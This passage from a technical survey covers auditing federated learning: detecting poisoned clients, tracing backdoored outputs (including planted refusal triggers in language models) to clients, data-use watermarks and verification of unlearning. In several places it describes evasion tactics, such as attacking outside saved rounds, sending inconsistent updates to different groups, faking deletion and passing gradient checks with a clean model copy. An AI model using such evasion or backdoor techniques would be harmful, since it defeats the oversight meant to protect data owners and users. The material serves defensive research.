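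Non-IID data made the tests less reliable. Xhemrishi and colleagues divided ISIC2019, a collection of skin images, among clients largely by imaging system, and the attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. The group tests were wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the horse attack. If the errors were independent, all eight tests would be right in only about 18% of runs. Under the threshold rule, the average error rate rose to 19.8%, or about six wrongly classified clients out of 15.

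In the one run on skin images without any attackers, FedGT still reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 26% to 16%. It can only have done so by excluding honest clients whose data biased the model. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes honest clients behave alike and call for a new test for non-IID data.

In a larger experiment, 30 clients formed 12 groups of six, and the threshold rule performed almost as well as the ideal defence against six attackers who mislabelled one class. The method is hard to scale to thousands of phones because the decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

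FedGT's attackers corrupt their data but otherwise follow the protocol. Attackers who manipulate their updates might escape detection more easily, though Xhemrishi and colleagues did not test this. A client contributes to several group sums, and the server can't check whether it sent the same update to each. In the four-client example, client 1 could send a bad update to {1,2} and a good one to {1,3}. The results would be bad, clean, clean, and the server would again identify client 2 as malicious. Preventing this would take a cryptographic proof that the updates match. An attacker who knew the testing round could also behave well in that round alone.

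### The cost in privacy

Smaller groups make an attacker easier to find, because fewer honest updates dilute the bad one, but they also reveal more about each member. The server sees every update if each group has only one client, and it can't trace a bad update to any particular client if they are all in one group.

Overlapping groups reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract the sums. Suppose three clients send 3, 5 and 7, and the groups are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The sums are 8, 10 and 12, and 8 + 10 − 12 = 6, which is twice client 1's update. The four-client arrangement is safer. The server can't isolate anyone, but it can calculate

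{1,2} + {3,4} − {1,3} = {2,4}

and so obtain the sum of the updates from clients 2 and 4. It could then test this sum as well. With client 1 as the only attacker, the test would come out clean and clear client 2, so the subtraction that costs clients some privacy also settles the open case.

Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that clients have the same privacy as under secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients involved in any combination of the group sums. This number is two in the four-client example, four in the main experiments and six in the experiment with 30 clients. Clients who collude with the server weaken this protection, since three members of a group of four could subtract their own updates from the group's sum and expose the fourth member's. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore assigns clients to random groups that neither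 the clients nor the server can predict, and reveals only the leading digits of each group's sum.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) avoids groups because they leave each client fewer others to hide among. Each client knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the global model, test what remains, and report the result to the server. With clients A, B and C, B's report covers A and C together, and C's report covers A and B together. The server calculates A's score from those two reports and similar tests of B's update alone and C's update alone, so A can't raise its score by lying about itself.

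In tests with nine clients, one of whom had trained on wrong labels, that client received the lowest score almost as often as under a method that needs individual updates. But the server has to rely on what clients report, so a client can lower the others' scores by lying. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients don't collude. They show that a client who contributes nothing can receive a positive score, so the method may miss free-riders.

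### Scoring clients over many rounds

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines FedGT's groups with the scoring method from *Quality Inference*. The server tests groups in every round after the first and changes their membership each time. It compares each group with the others in the same round and with those in the rounds before and after, then awards or deducts points as in *Quality Inference*. After 20 rounds, it uses the clients' total points to separate suspects from the rest.

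The table shows how well this worked with five attackers among 15 clients. It uses the F1 score, which combines missed attackers and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × attackers caught ÷ (2 × attackers caught + attackers missed + honest clients flagged)

An audit that catches four of five attackers and flags one honest client scores 8/(8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. The last column is for a comparison method that measures how closely each client's update matches the global one. The server can't normally do this under secure aggregation.

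| Data | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, all rounds | Points, all rounds | Similarity of single updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Skin images, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Repeating FedGT nearly solved the problem on IID data, where mistakes are mostly random and average out. It helped much less on non-IID data, probably because an honest client with unusual data looks suspicious in every round. The points system did better, but its results still varied widely with a single attacker, averaging 0.72 on non-IID CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.36 between runs.

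The attack in these tests was easy to notice because the attackers shifted every label by one class, which made the model worse at everything. Repeated testing also reduces privacy. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same one. If it tests {1,2} and {1,3} in one round and {2,3} in the next, it can come close to isolating client 1's model. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

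### Looking for backdoors in group sums

Overall accuracy is a poor test for targeted attacks. With five attackers and no defence, the model misclassified 38% of horses as deer, but its overall accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points below the ideal. FedGT did better because the server measured accuracy on horses alone. An auditor could check every class this way, but would still miss a well-made backdoor because the server's test images don't contain the trigger.

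*Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed Meta-FL, which uses statistics to compare the summed updates of groups of clients. Averages over five clients have about a fifth of the variance of single updates, so an unusual average stands out more. All six defences they tried let fewer backdoors through when applied to groups, although three remained ineffective against model replacement.

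The comparison favoured Meta-FL because it matched the number of bad groups to the number of bad single updates, not the proportion of attackers. One bad group among 15 groups of five means one attacker among 75 clients, while one bad update among 15 means one attacker among 15. Meta-FL also doesn't identify the attacker within a bad group. SAFELearning looks for unusually large group sums, which works only if attackers have to scale up their updates.

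None of these studies used elicitation on group sums, so we can only infer how well it would work. The server could add a group's average update to the global model and probe the result like any other model. An attacker has a weight of 1/4 in a group of four, compared with 1/15 in the full average. FedGT's decoder works with any test that sorts groups into clean and bad, so a server could search each group's image classifier for a trigger with Neural Cleanse, or send each group's language model a list of harmful requests. The harmful requests seem most promising for attacks like the one by Ye and colleagues, which weakened refusals without a trigger. CHORUS's tests for copied and memorised refusals might also work, but they would need new cut-offs because averaging weakens both signs.

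A backdoor at a quarter of its strength may not respond to a probe. Adapters could make this worse. If the server averages LoRA's two thin matrices separately, the group's correction contains only a sixteenth of the attacker's own product BA, plus mixtures of its matrices with those of other clients. Once a backdoor is in the global model, every client starts from it in the next round, and every group may fail the test. The server would have to test before the backdoor enters the global model, or measure whether each group's update strengthens or weakens it. Honest clients with unusual data could still cause false alarms, as they do in FedGT.

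Protected hardware makes it possible to probe individual updates without showing them to the server. *CrowdGuard* (2022) has clients examine each other's models inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, and compares the models' internal signals to find backdoors. Checking 20 models added 29.5 seconds on average. Because each model is checked separately, a malicious update isn't diluted as it would be in a group sum, but clients have to trust the hardware to keep their updates private.

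## Tracing a harmful output back to a client

Some attacks pass every check during training and become apparent only when a user sees the finished model misbehave. The model might label a photograph with a small sticker as "bird", or refuse to answer a question about migraine. An auditor investigating such an output already has an input that triggers the misbehaviour, whereas earlier audits had to search for one. To find the client responsible, the auditor needs records from training, including individual clients' updates.

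### Scoring each client's influence

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLForensics, a method for tracing a classifier's mistakes to malicious clients. During training, the server saves the global model and the participating clients' updates, by default every tenth round. When someone later reports a misclassified input, the server calculates how far each client's saved updates pushed the model towards that mistake.

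The calculation uses the loss ℓ(x, y; w), which measures how far a model with parameters w is from giving input x the label y. Here y is the wrong label, so the loss falls as the attack takes hold. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Multiplying it by a client's update, parameter by parameter, and adding up the products estimates how much that update alone would have changed the loss. A client's influence is the sum of these changes with the sign reversed:

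sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δᵢ,ₜ

The sum covers the saved rounds t in which client i took part. Δᵢ,ₜ is the client's update, and αₜ is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the combined update the server applies.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 1. Client A's update is (0.5, 0), so its dot product with the gradient is −1 and its influence is 1, which means A pushed the model towards the wrong label. Client B's update is (0, 0.5), so its dot product is 0.5 and its influence is −0.5, which means B pushed the model away from that label.

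### Telling attackers from honest clients

An honest client whose photographs are mostly of birds also teaches the model to answer "bird", so it can have as much influence on the mistake as an attacker. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, using the same label but a different input, such as an image of random noise. The bird client pushes the model towards "bird" on the noise image too, while the attacker has less effect there because it trains the model to give the wrong label only when the trigger is present.

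The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Any cluster with a positive average influence is suspect. For each suspect cluster, the server calculates

ratio = sum of s′ ÷ sum of s

and flags the cluster if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect clusters combined. Clients that fit into no cluster face the same threshold individually.

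For example, 20 attackers average 4 on the first score and 0.4 on the second, a ratio of 0.1. Ten bird clients average 3 on both, a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is (8 + 30)/(80 + 30), or about 0.35, so the server flags the attackers and clears the bird clients.

However, the combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster is always at or below it. If there is only one suspect cluster, the server flags it even if all its members are honest.

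### What the guarantee assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that the two scores point in the right direction under a formal definition of an attack. In every saved round, for every malicious client m and honest client h, the definition requires

ℓ(x, y; wₜ + Δₘ) ≤ ℓ(x, y; wₜ + Δₕ)

ℓ(x′, y; wₜ + Δₕ) ≤ ℓ(x′, y; wₜ + Δₘ)

where x is the attacker's input and x′ is a genuine example of class y. The first line means that a malicious update moves the model at least as far towards the wrong answer as any honest update. The second means that an honest update helps at least as much with genuine examples.

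If the loss changes linearly over such small steps and every client takes part in the saved rounds, the first line implies that an attacker's s is at least as high as any honest client's, and the second implies that its s′ is no higher. This ranks the clients but doesn't ensure a gap between attackers and honest clients, so the clustering could still put an honest client among the attackers.

The definition also excludes the hardest case. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a mark resembling the attacker's trigger in the corner of every image. If most of that hospital's patients have the disease the attacker chose as the target label, its honest updates could contribute more to the mistake than some malicious ones. The first line would then be false, and the guarantee would not apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments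 for such cases.

### Results on five datasets

The experiments used 100 clients, or 40 for the fruit photographs, and a fifth of them were malicious. Two of the three attacks used a fixed trigger, and one of these also optimised the malicious updates. The third used no trigger and instead mislabelled unusual inputs, such as unripe bananas as "cucumber". Each pair of figures in the table gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate.

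| Data | Fixed trigger | Fixed trigger, optimised updates | Unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 3.8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 87.5% / 3.1% |

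These are strong results on non-IID data, though they rest on one randomly chosen misclassified input per dataset. FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, caught only 15% of the attackers in the first CIFAR-10 test and flagged 54% of the honest clients. FLForensics needed the second score, without which it wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients in that test.

Tracing is harder in small federations. By default, a cluster needs at least seven members, and Jia and colleagues had to enter each client's scores twice in the 40-client test, which had only eight attackers. *FedAttr* tested FLForensics on a language model trained by ten clients, three of whom had used watermarked documents, and the method flagged nobody. With a different clustering algorithm, it caught between 33% and 100% of the three but also flagged 19% to 24% of the others. The three were following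 the training protocol, so this wasn't the kind of attack FLForensics was built for, but ten is a realistic number of clients for a federation of hospitals or banks.

### Attackers who hold back

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who changed their behaviour to avoid being traced. The table shows some of these tests on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's behaviour | Attack success rate | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
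|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in every round | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% chance of attacking in each round | 55% | 90% | 1.3% |
| 20% chance of attacking in each round | 20% | 65% | 1.3% |
| Attacks every tenth round | 12% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Puts the trigger in random places | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Uses a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 0% | 12.5% |

They conclude that attackers can escape only by weakening their attack. That is broadly right, but some attackers may be content with a 20% success rate if a third of them are never caught. The last row is more worrying for honest clients, because FLForensics accused ten of them and none of the 20 attackers, even though the attack had almost completely failed.

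None of these attackers timed its attacks around the rounds the server saved. If the server saves every tenth round and the attackers know which one, they can send honest updates in that round and attack in the other nine. Choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping them secret would make this harder.

FLForensics doesn't work for attacks that make the model worse at everything, because then the reported input is no different from any other.

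### Tracing generated text

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) scores the clients on every token and adds up each client's scores.

The server builds the global model by taking a weighted average of the clients' models. Before any non-linear step, the output of each layer of the global model is therefore the average, with the same weights, of what the clients' versions of that layer would produce from the same input. An auditor with the clients' models can calculate each client's output separately.

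Doing this for every layer would be slow and would include much that is unrelated to the answer. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. ProToken reads only the final layer of each part in the last few blocks, where task-specific knowledge tends to be concentrated.

For each token, ProToken runs the global model and records the input to each chosen layer. It calculates the gradient of the chosen token's score with respect to the layer's output, which shows how strongly each neuron affected the choice. It then feeds the recorded input through every client's version of the layer and calculates

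client's score = sum over tokens and layers of (output of client's layer · gradient)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the gradient is (2, 0), so only the first neuron matters for this token. Client A's version outputs (3, 1) and scores 6. Client B's outputs (1, 9) and scores only 2, because its large value is on the second neuron, which has no effect.

In one example, three hospitals train a medical assistant, and one of them has planted a backdoor that causes refusals. The word "I'm" gives almost no evidence about which hospital is responsible, because all three started from the same model. The word "sorry" gives slight evidence against the culprit, and the evidence accumulates over the rest of the refusal.

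Finally, ProToken raises e to the power of each client's score and divides by the total, so that the clients' shares add up to one. This magnifies differences, so scores of 12 and 10 become shares of 88% and 12%, which shouldn't be read as probabilities of guilt. The formula also ignores each client's weight in the average. That made no difference in the main tests, where all clients had equal amounts of data, but when the amounts differ, a small clinic could receive as much blame as a large hospital.

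### What the 98.62% accuracy means

ProToken correctly identified a responsible client 98.62% of the time on average. The main tests covered all 16 pairings of four small language models (270 million to one billion parameters) with four subjects: medicine, finance, mathematics and coding. Each federation had six clients, which all took part in all ten rounds. Two of the clients had trained their models to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained "!!!BadMagic!!!". Gill and colleagues used five test prompts and scored only answers that contained the planted refusal. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The backdoor was still weak in the first round or two, and accuracy rose quickly after that.

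Naming either of the two malicious clients counted as correct, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. Scoring single layers without the gradient gave an average accuracy of 36%, hardly better than guessing. Adding the gradient raised the average to 66%, and combining several layers as well raised accuracy to 100% in the final round. Tracing an answer took between one and two seconds.

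A larger test of ProToken used 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, on coding tasks. Accuracy was 92% for one model and 95% for another, while guessing among all 55 clients would have been right 45% of the time. Ten clients took part in each round, and ProToken scores only those whose models went into the global model under examination. With 25 attackers, at least one was almost certain to be among the ten. A lone attacker among 55 clients would be among the ten in only 18% of rounds, and in the other rounds ProToken would have to attribute the output to another client. FLForensics is less exposed to this problem because it adds up influence over many rounds.

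In a federation that trains adapters, ProToken also needs those adapters to change the layers it reads. Otherwise, those layers are identical across clients, and every client gets the same score.

### When tracing blames the wrong client

A client can contribute to a harmful output without doing anything wrong. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), an earlier method for classifiers, counts a client as responsible for a prediction if the client's training data contain the predicted label. That definition suits the paper's aim of rewarding useful clients, since a hospital with many images of a rare condition deserves credit when the model recognises it. But the same hospital would also count as responsible if the model diagnosed the condition in a patient who didn't have it.

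TraceFL can still find a faulty client in some cases. When one of ten clients had trained with one class mislabelled, TraceFL identified it in every test on images, while FedDebug averaged 32%. ProToken's tests are less reassuring about honest clients with rare data, because no honest client in them had any reason to produce the planted refusal. If only one hospital has records of a rare disease, ProToken will probably rank that hospital first for any answer about the disease, whether right or wrong. FLForensics partly addresses this problem with its second score, which clears clients that push every input towards the same label. It cannot clear honest clients whose data resemble the attacker's input.

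According to Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a falsely accused client can lose its reputation, its place in future projects, and payments for taking part. Excluding an honest hospital may also make the model worse for patients like its own.

Sometimes several clients are responsible for a harmful output. FLForensics can flag any number of them and missed 5% of the attackers when they made up 40% of clients. ProToken ranks clients but has no rule for how many to blame. In the six-client tests, both malicious clients had much larger shares than the honest ones, so an auditor could have identified the pair by eye. Neither method shows whether one client's contribution would have been enough to cause the output on its own.

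The report that starts the investigation may also be false. An auditor should first check that the saved model produces the reported output, but even a real mistake may not come from an attack. Jia and colleagues propose classifying a mistake as ordinary if the two influence scores are of similar size in every suspect cluster. Their test correctly classified 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes are far more common than attacks. If ten of 1,000 reported errors come from an attack, about ten attack inputs and 20 ordinary mistakes would go on to the tracing stage, where the server always flags someone if there is a suspect cluster. A malicious user could also design an input to frame another client, which Jia and colleagues leave for future work.

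ProToken has no such test. Its shares always add up to one, even if the answer came entirely from what the model learned before the federation began. Gill and colleagues recognise that this earlier learning is hard to separate from what the model learned during the federation, so they used planted refusals to test the method.

One safeguard is to require repeated evidence before naming a client. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) does this for federations with anonymous clients. One committee can link faults by the same client without learning its identity, and a separate committee can identify the client only after a set number of linked faults. The faults in *VeilFL* are duplicate submissions and updates that fail a size check, not harmful outputs. A similar rule for traced outputs would protect clients from one-off errors, but it would give less protection to an honest client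 with unusual data, because the tracing method may wrongly identify that client every time.

### The cost of keeping every update

FLForensics needed between 3 and 22 gigabytes of storage in its main tests, which is little for a data centre. The cost grows with

saved rounds × (clients per round + 1) × size of what each client sends

where the extra 1 is for the global model. With 150 saved rounds, 100 clients and adapters of 80 megabytes, the size in the CHORUS experiments, this comes to about 1.2 terabytes. For a full model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, it is about 30 terabytes. Saving fewer rounds reduces the cost. In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics made no mistakes with 50 saved rounds, and with ten it wrongly flagged three of the 80 honest clients. ProToken needs the clients' models from only one round, and the server could keep just the layers it reads.

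The privacy risk is harder to reduce. ProToken uses no raw data, but Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from updates. *SecLoRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the thin matrices in adapters can also leak sensitive data. A server that normally deletes updates after averaging would have to keep them for as long as someone might report a bad output, possibly years. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into the server, but they accept that stored updates create an extra risk if someone does so after training.

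Both methods need individual updates, so secure aggregation rules them out in their present form. *FedAttr* partly avoids this problem by estimating a client's update from group sums. The server requests the sum of updates from a group that includes the client and subtracts the sum from another group that doesn't. Over several pairs of groups, the other clients' updates roughly cancel, leaving a noisy estimate of the client's own. The other members of the two groups must differ, since otherwise the subtraction would reveal the client's update exactly.

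FLForensics might work with such estimates, because its influence formula only multiplies and adds. The influence of a group's summed update is the sum of its members' influences, so the server could calculate the group's influence without seeing any single update. Jia and colleagues didn't test this, and their experiments first scaled every update to the same length, which a server can't do with updates it can't see. *FedAttr* also assumes that clients follow the protocol. As in group testing, a malicious client could mislead the server by sending different updates to different groups.

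## Checking whether clients followed the rules on data and computation

Clients can break some rules without leaving a harmful output to trace back to them. They can train on forbidden or supposedly deleted records, skip the training, or spy on other clients' data. An auditor therefore has to look for signs of the data or for evidence of what the client computed.

### Testing whether a model learned from particular records

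Membership inference uses the tendency of models to do better on records they trained on. In its simplest form, the auditor measures the model's loss on a record and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold.

A low loss may also mean that the record is easy to predict. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can work out how often such a test would raise a false alarm. The auditor would have to train the same model many times without the record and see how often the loss was still low. That requires the rest of the training data, which developers of commercial models keep private and which no single party in a federation has.

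Some researchers estimate the false alarm rate using records that can't be in the training data, such as articles written after training ended. But newer articles mention new events and dates, and the model's loss on them may be higher for that reason alone. The record being tested may also be unusual. Suppose that models not trained on it have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on randomness in training, while their loss on the comparison records is always 1. A test that flags any record with a loss below 0.5 would appear never to raise a false alarm, but it would wrongly flag this record half the time.

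Membership tests are also weak on large models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) found that they can work on pretrained language models, but with an area under the curve below 0.7 in practical settings.

Random marks solve the problem of false alarms. Before releasing an article, its owner adds a mark chosen at random from a large set, such as a code number. The auditor later measures the model's loss on every possible mark and ranks them. If the model never trained on the article, the published mark is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. For a test that raises an alarm when the published mark has one of the k lowest losses,

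false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible marks

With 1,000 possible marks and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. The auditor doesn't need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of mark.

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes how data owners can test whether a model was trained on their data. For each of many records, such as images or texts, the owner makes two slightly different versions, publishes one chosen by coin toss, and keeps the other secret. Later, the owner runs a membership test on both versions of each record and counts how often the published one scores higher. If the model wasn't trained on the data, this should happen about half the time, and the probability of it happening for at least 65 of 100 records is about 0.2%. The owner needs only the model's outputs and can stop testing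 as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Huang, Gong and Reiter capped the false-positive rate at 5% and tested the method on three collections of small images, with the owner supplying 10% of the training data. It detected the owner's data in all 20 runs on each collection and raised no false alarms in runs without that data. On CIFAR-10, detection fell to 19 of 20 runs when the owner supplied 5% of the training data, 11 with 2%, and 8 with 1%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, 1% was enough for detection in all 20 runs.

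*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) tested the same method with little marked data and concluded that such cases remain a major challenge. *RepoMark* (2025), which presents a way to mark computer code, calls the same method the only data-use audit with a rigorous limit on false detections, but says it is designed mainly for whole datasets. This matters in a large federation, where a client may have trained on only a few of an owner's records.

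### Marked text in a federation

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tests whether averaging removes a mark that is present in only a few clients' data. In a simulated federation of 30 clients, two trained on text from a language model that favoured certain words, determined by a secret key. A model trained on such text picks up a slight tendency to favour the same words, which anyone with the key can measure.

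The preference survived averaging with the other 28 clients. In the clearest case, the probability of so strong a preference arising by chance was about 10⁻²⁴. Larger models retained the mark better. On ordinary web text, the probability of a chance result was 17% for a model with 70 million parameters, which is not convincing evidence of the mark, but about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for one with 410 million. A second type of watermark, which leaves the overall distribution of words unchanged, produced no measurable trace in any of the models.

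The server can easily remove the mark. Updates from clients with marked text differed visibly from the rest, so Huang, Shao and Baluta had the server filter out unusual updates before averaging. The probabilities rose to between 23% and 61%, too high to count as evidence, while the model's loss increased by at most 0.34%. They treat this as an attack by a dishonest server, but honest servers use the same kind of filter against poisoning. Filtering against poisoning may therefore also destroy the evidence of which data a federation used.

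Even if the mark survives, finding it in the global model doesn't show which client trained on the data. To identify the client, the auditor needs individual clients' updates, or estimates of them from group sums, as in *FedAttr*.

### Who has to place the mark

Someone who wants the audit to succeed has to mark the data before training starts. For example, a publisher can mark its articles before releasing them and later look for the mark in a federation's global model. A client that trained on copied articles may not know they contained a mark.

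The data-use tests can catch a client that uses someone else's marked data, but not one that misuses data it produced itself. Suppose a hospital is forbidden to train on the records of patients who refused consent. The hospital created those records, so no outsider had a chance to mark them, and the hospital has no reason to add a mark that could be used against it.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes that clients watermark their own images before training and prove that their gradients are well formed. The watermark could help an honest client show where its images came from, but a dishonest client could leave it off or add it to images it shouldn't be using.

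Clients have a reason to mark their own data if they suspect the server. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) describes a server that sends one client an average made only from that client's updates. The client's model then memorises its training records, which makes it easier for the server to recover them.

A client can check whether the server averaged honestly by deliberately mislabeling a few of its own examples and training on them. Other clients don't have these false labels, so an honest average should weaken their effect. Suppose the client's own model gives the false label for 90% of the examples. If the model the server returns gives it for only 20%, the server has probably averaged honestly. If the figure is still 85%, the server has probably returned the client's own model. This test and two similar ones detected the server's manipulation within one or two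 rounds, with F1 scores of around 0.7. But the client has to poison its own update, so a server that screens updates for poisoning might mistake it for an attacker.

### Has the model forgotten deleted data?

Data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data. Deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. Retraining the model without the data is the surest remedy, but it takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the existing model with less computation.

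*VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lets a client that leaves a federation check whether the server has removed the client's influence from the model. The model's accuracy may hardly change when one client in 100 leaves, so the client instead chooses some unusual records as markers. In one version, it looks for records that the model misclassifies, such as handwritten sevens classified as twos. It trains its local model to classify them as twos with more confidence and sends the server the resulting update.

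The server then runs its unlearning method, and for several rounds the client calculates

change = loss on the markers after unlearning − loss on the markers before unlearning

If the loss rises by at least an agreed amount, the client accepts that the model has forgotten the markers. Gao and colleagues chose unusual records because other clients are unlikely to have taught the model the same thing. A backdoor trigger would be even more distinctive, but it would put a backdoor into everyone's model. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) builds on this idea and also aims to make unlearning more efficient and more private.

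The basic version of VeriFi assumes a trustworthy server. A dishonest one could make the model forget the markers and keep what it learned from the client's other records. It could also change only the model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) demonstrated two ways of doing this with image classifiers.

One method faked the deletion of a whole class by retraining only the model's last layer until its predictions for images of that class seemed uncertain. The earlier layers kept what they had learned. Another method faked the deletion of single images by placing a filter in front of the unchanged model. When someone submitted a supposedly deleted image, the filter returned the model's answer for a different image of the same class that the model had never trained on. Both methods evaded checks based on the model's outputs about 97% of the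 time.

A client can bypass the filter while it is in the federation, because it receives the global model and can run the model on its own computer. After it leaves, it may have to rely on the server's answers.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal signals before and after unlearning. The signals for deleted images should change more than those for similar images that the model was allowed to keep. The test was correct for 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of single-image deletions, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes. But the auditor needs a system that accurately reports the model's internal signals, and a provider that controls this system could report the signals of a different model.

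Another option is to make the provider log every step of its retraining, including the model before the step, the batch of records used and the model afterwards. The auditor repeats the steps and checks that the results match and that no batch contains a deleted record. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a provider can pass this check and still preserve information from the deleted records. Whenever a deleted record would have come up, the provider uses the most similar remaining record with the same label. If a patient withdraws a scan, for example, the provider trains instead on the most similar scan from another patient with the same diagnosis.

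Every step in that log is genuine, so even an exact check of the computation would not reveal that the provider cheated in its choice of records. An auditor who fixed the order of the remaining records in advance should be able to prevent this particular trick.

In a federation, a client may be the party that has to delete the data. A hospital can tell a patient that it has deleted a record but still train on it. VeriFi can't detect this because it relies on the client to mark the data and check the result.

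### Testing a client's copy of the model

An auditor can also ask a client to perform a calculation whose answer the auditor already knows. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) presents such a test for federations of organisations with a trusted server. The test is designed to detect clients that alter the global model to extract information about other clients' data. In one attack, the client changes the model while using it to generate imitations of that data. In another, the client raises the model's loss on chosen records to make it easier to tell whether they were used in training.

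In each round, the server uses a secret number to select 16 examples that no client can predict. It sends them to every client with the global model, and each client calculates the gradient on them. The gradient depends on the model's parameters, so a client that has altered its model gets a different gradient. Each client condenses its gradient into a fingerprint, and the server compares it with the fingerprint of its own gradient.

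The simplest fingerprint would be a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data change at all. But honest computers can calculate different gradients from the same data, because they round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When Kuehne-Schlinkert compared four machines, exact hashes differed for every pair with different hardware or software.

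The fingerprint therefore allows for small differences. The client rounds each number in the gradient to a multiple of 1% of the average size, divides the numbers into blocks of 256, and hashes each block separately. The server calculates

mismatch = blocks with different hashes ÷ blocks compared

and flags the client if the mismatch is above 0.05. To save time, the server can compare 256 randomly chosen blocks instead of all of them. If 12 blocks differ, the mismatch is 12/256 = 0.047 and the client passes. If 13 differ, it is 0.051 and the client fails.

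| Difference from the server | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Same processor type and operating system, different machine | 0.0042 |
| Different operating system | 0.0208 |
| Different processor type | 0.0250 |
| Different processor type and operating system | 0.0321 |
| Graphics processor instead of ordinary processor | 0.016 to 0.868 |
| Altered model, lowest value in the main test | 0.65 |
| Altered model, imitation attack on a larger network | 0.89 |

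Running a model on a GPU can change its answers as much as altering the model would, so Kuehne-Schlinkert requires every client to compute its answers on a CPU. The server treats a wrong answer as tampering even if the client blames its GPU.

Honest clients can fail this check by chance. If 3.21% of all blocks differ in every round, a random sample of 256 contains about eight differing blocks on average. In about one round in 14, though, it contains 13 or more, and the honest client fails. Comparing more blocks would reduce this risk. The main test could not reveal the problem because it simulated all the clients on one computer, where honest fingerprints matched the server's exactly.

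That test used CIFAR-10 and five clients, one or two of them malicious. Over eight runs of each attack, the fingerprints identified the attacker in all 48 cases where it had altered its model, with no false positives. A second test on industrial quality-control data also gave 48 out of 48. The method also worked with 50 clients, 40% of them malicious. Colluding clients can't influence the comparison, because the server checks each client against the server's own calculation instead of against the majority. The server needed 32 milliseconds per round, and each client's answer was 4.35 kilobytes.

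### Why a clean copy defeats the test

Kuehne-Schlinkert then let the same attackers keep a second copy of the model. The attackers answered the server with an unaltered copy and carried out the attack on the other. The test caught none of them in 48 cases. Their fingerprints were identical to those of honest clients, so a different tolerance wouldn't have helped.

The server sees only the answer the client reports. Anyone who has the global model and the 16 examples can calculate the correct answer, whatever else they do with the model. A correct answer therefore shows only that the client can run the right model, not that it trained with that model or left every other copy alone.

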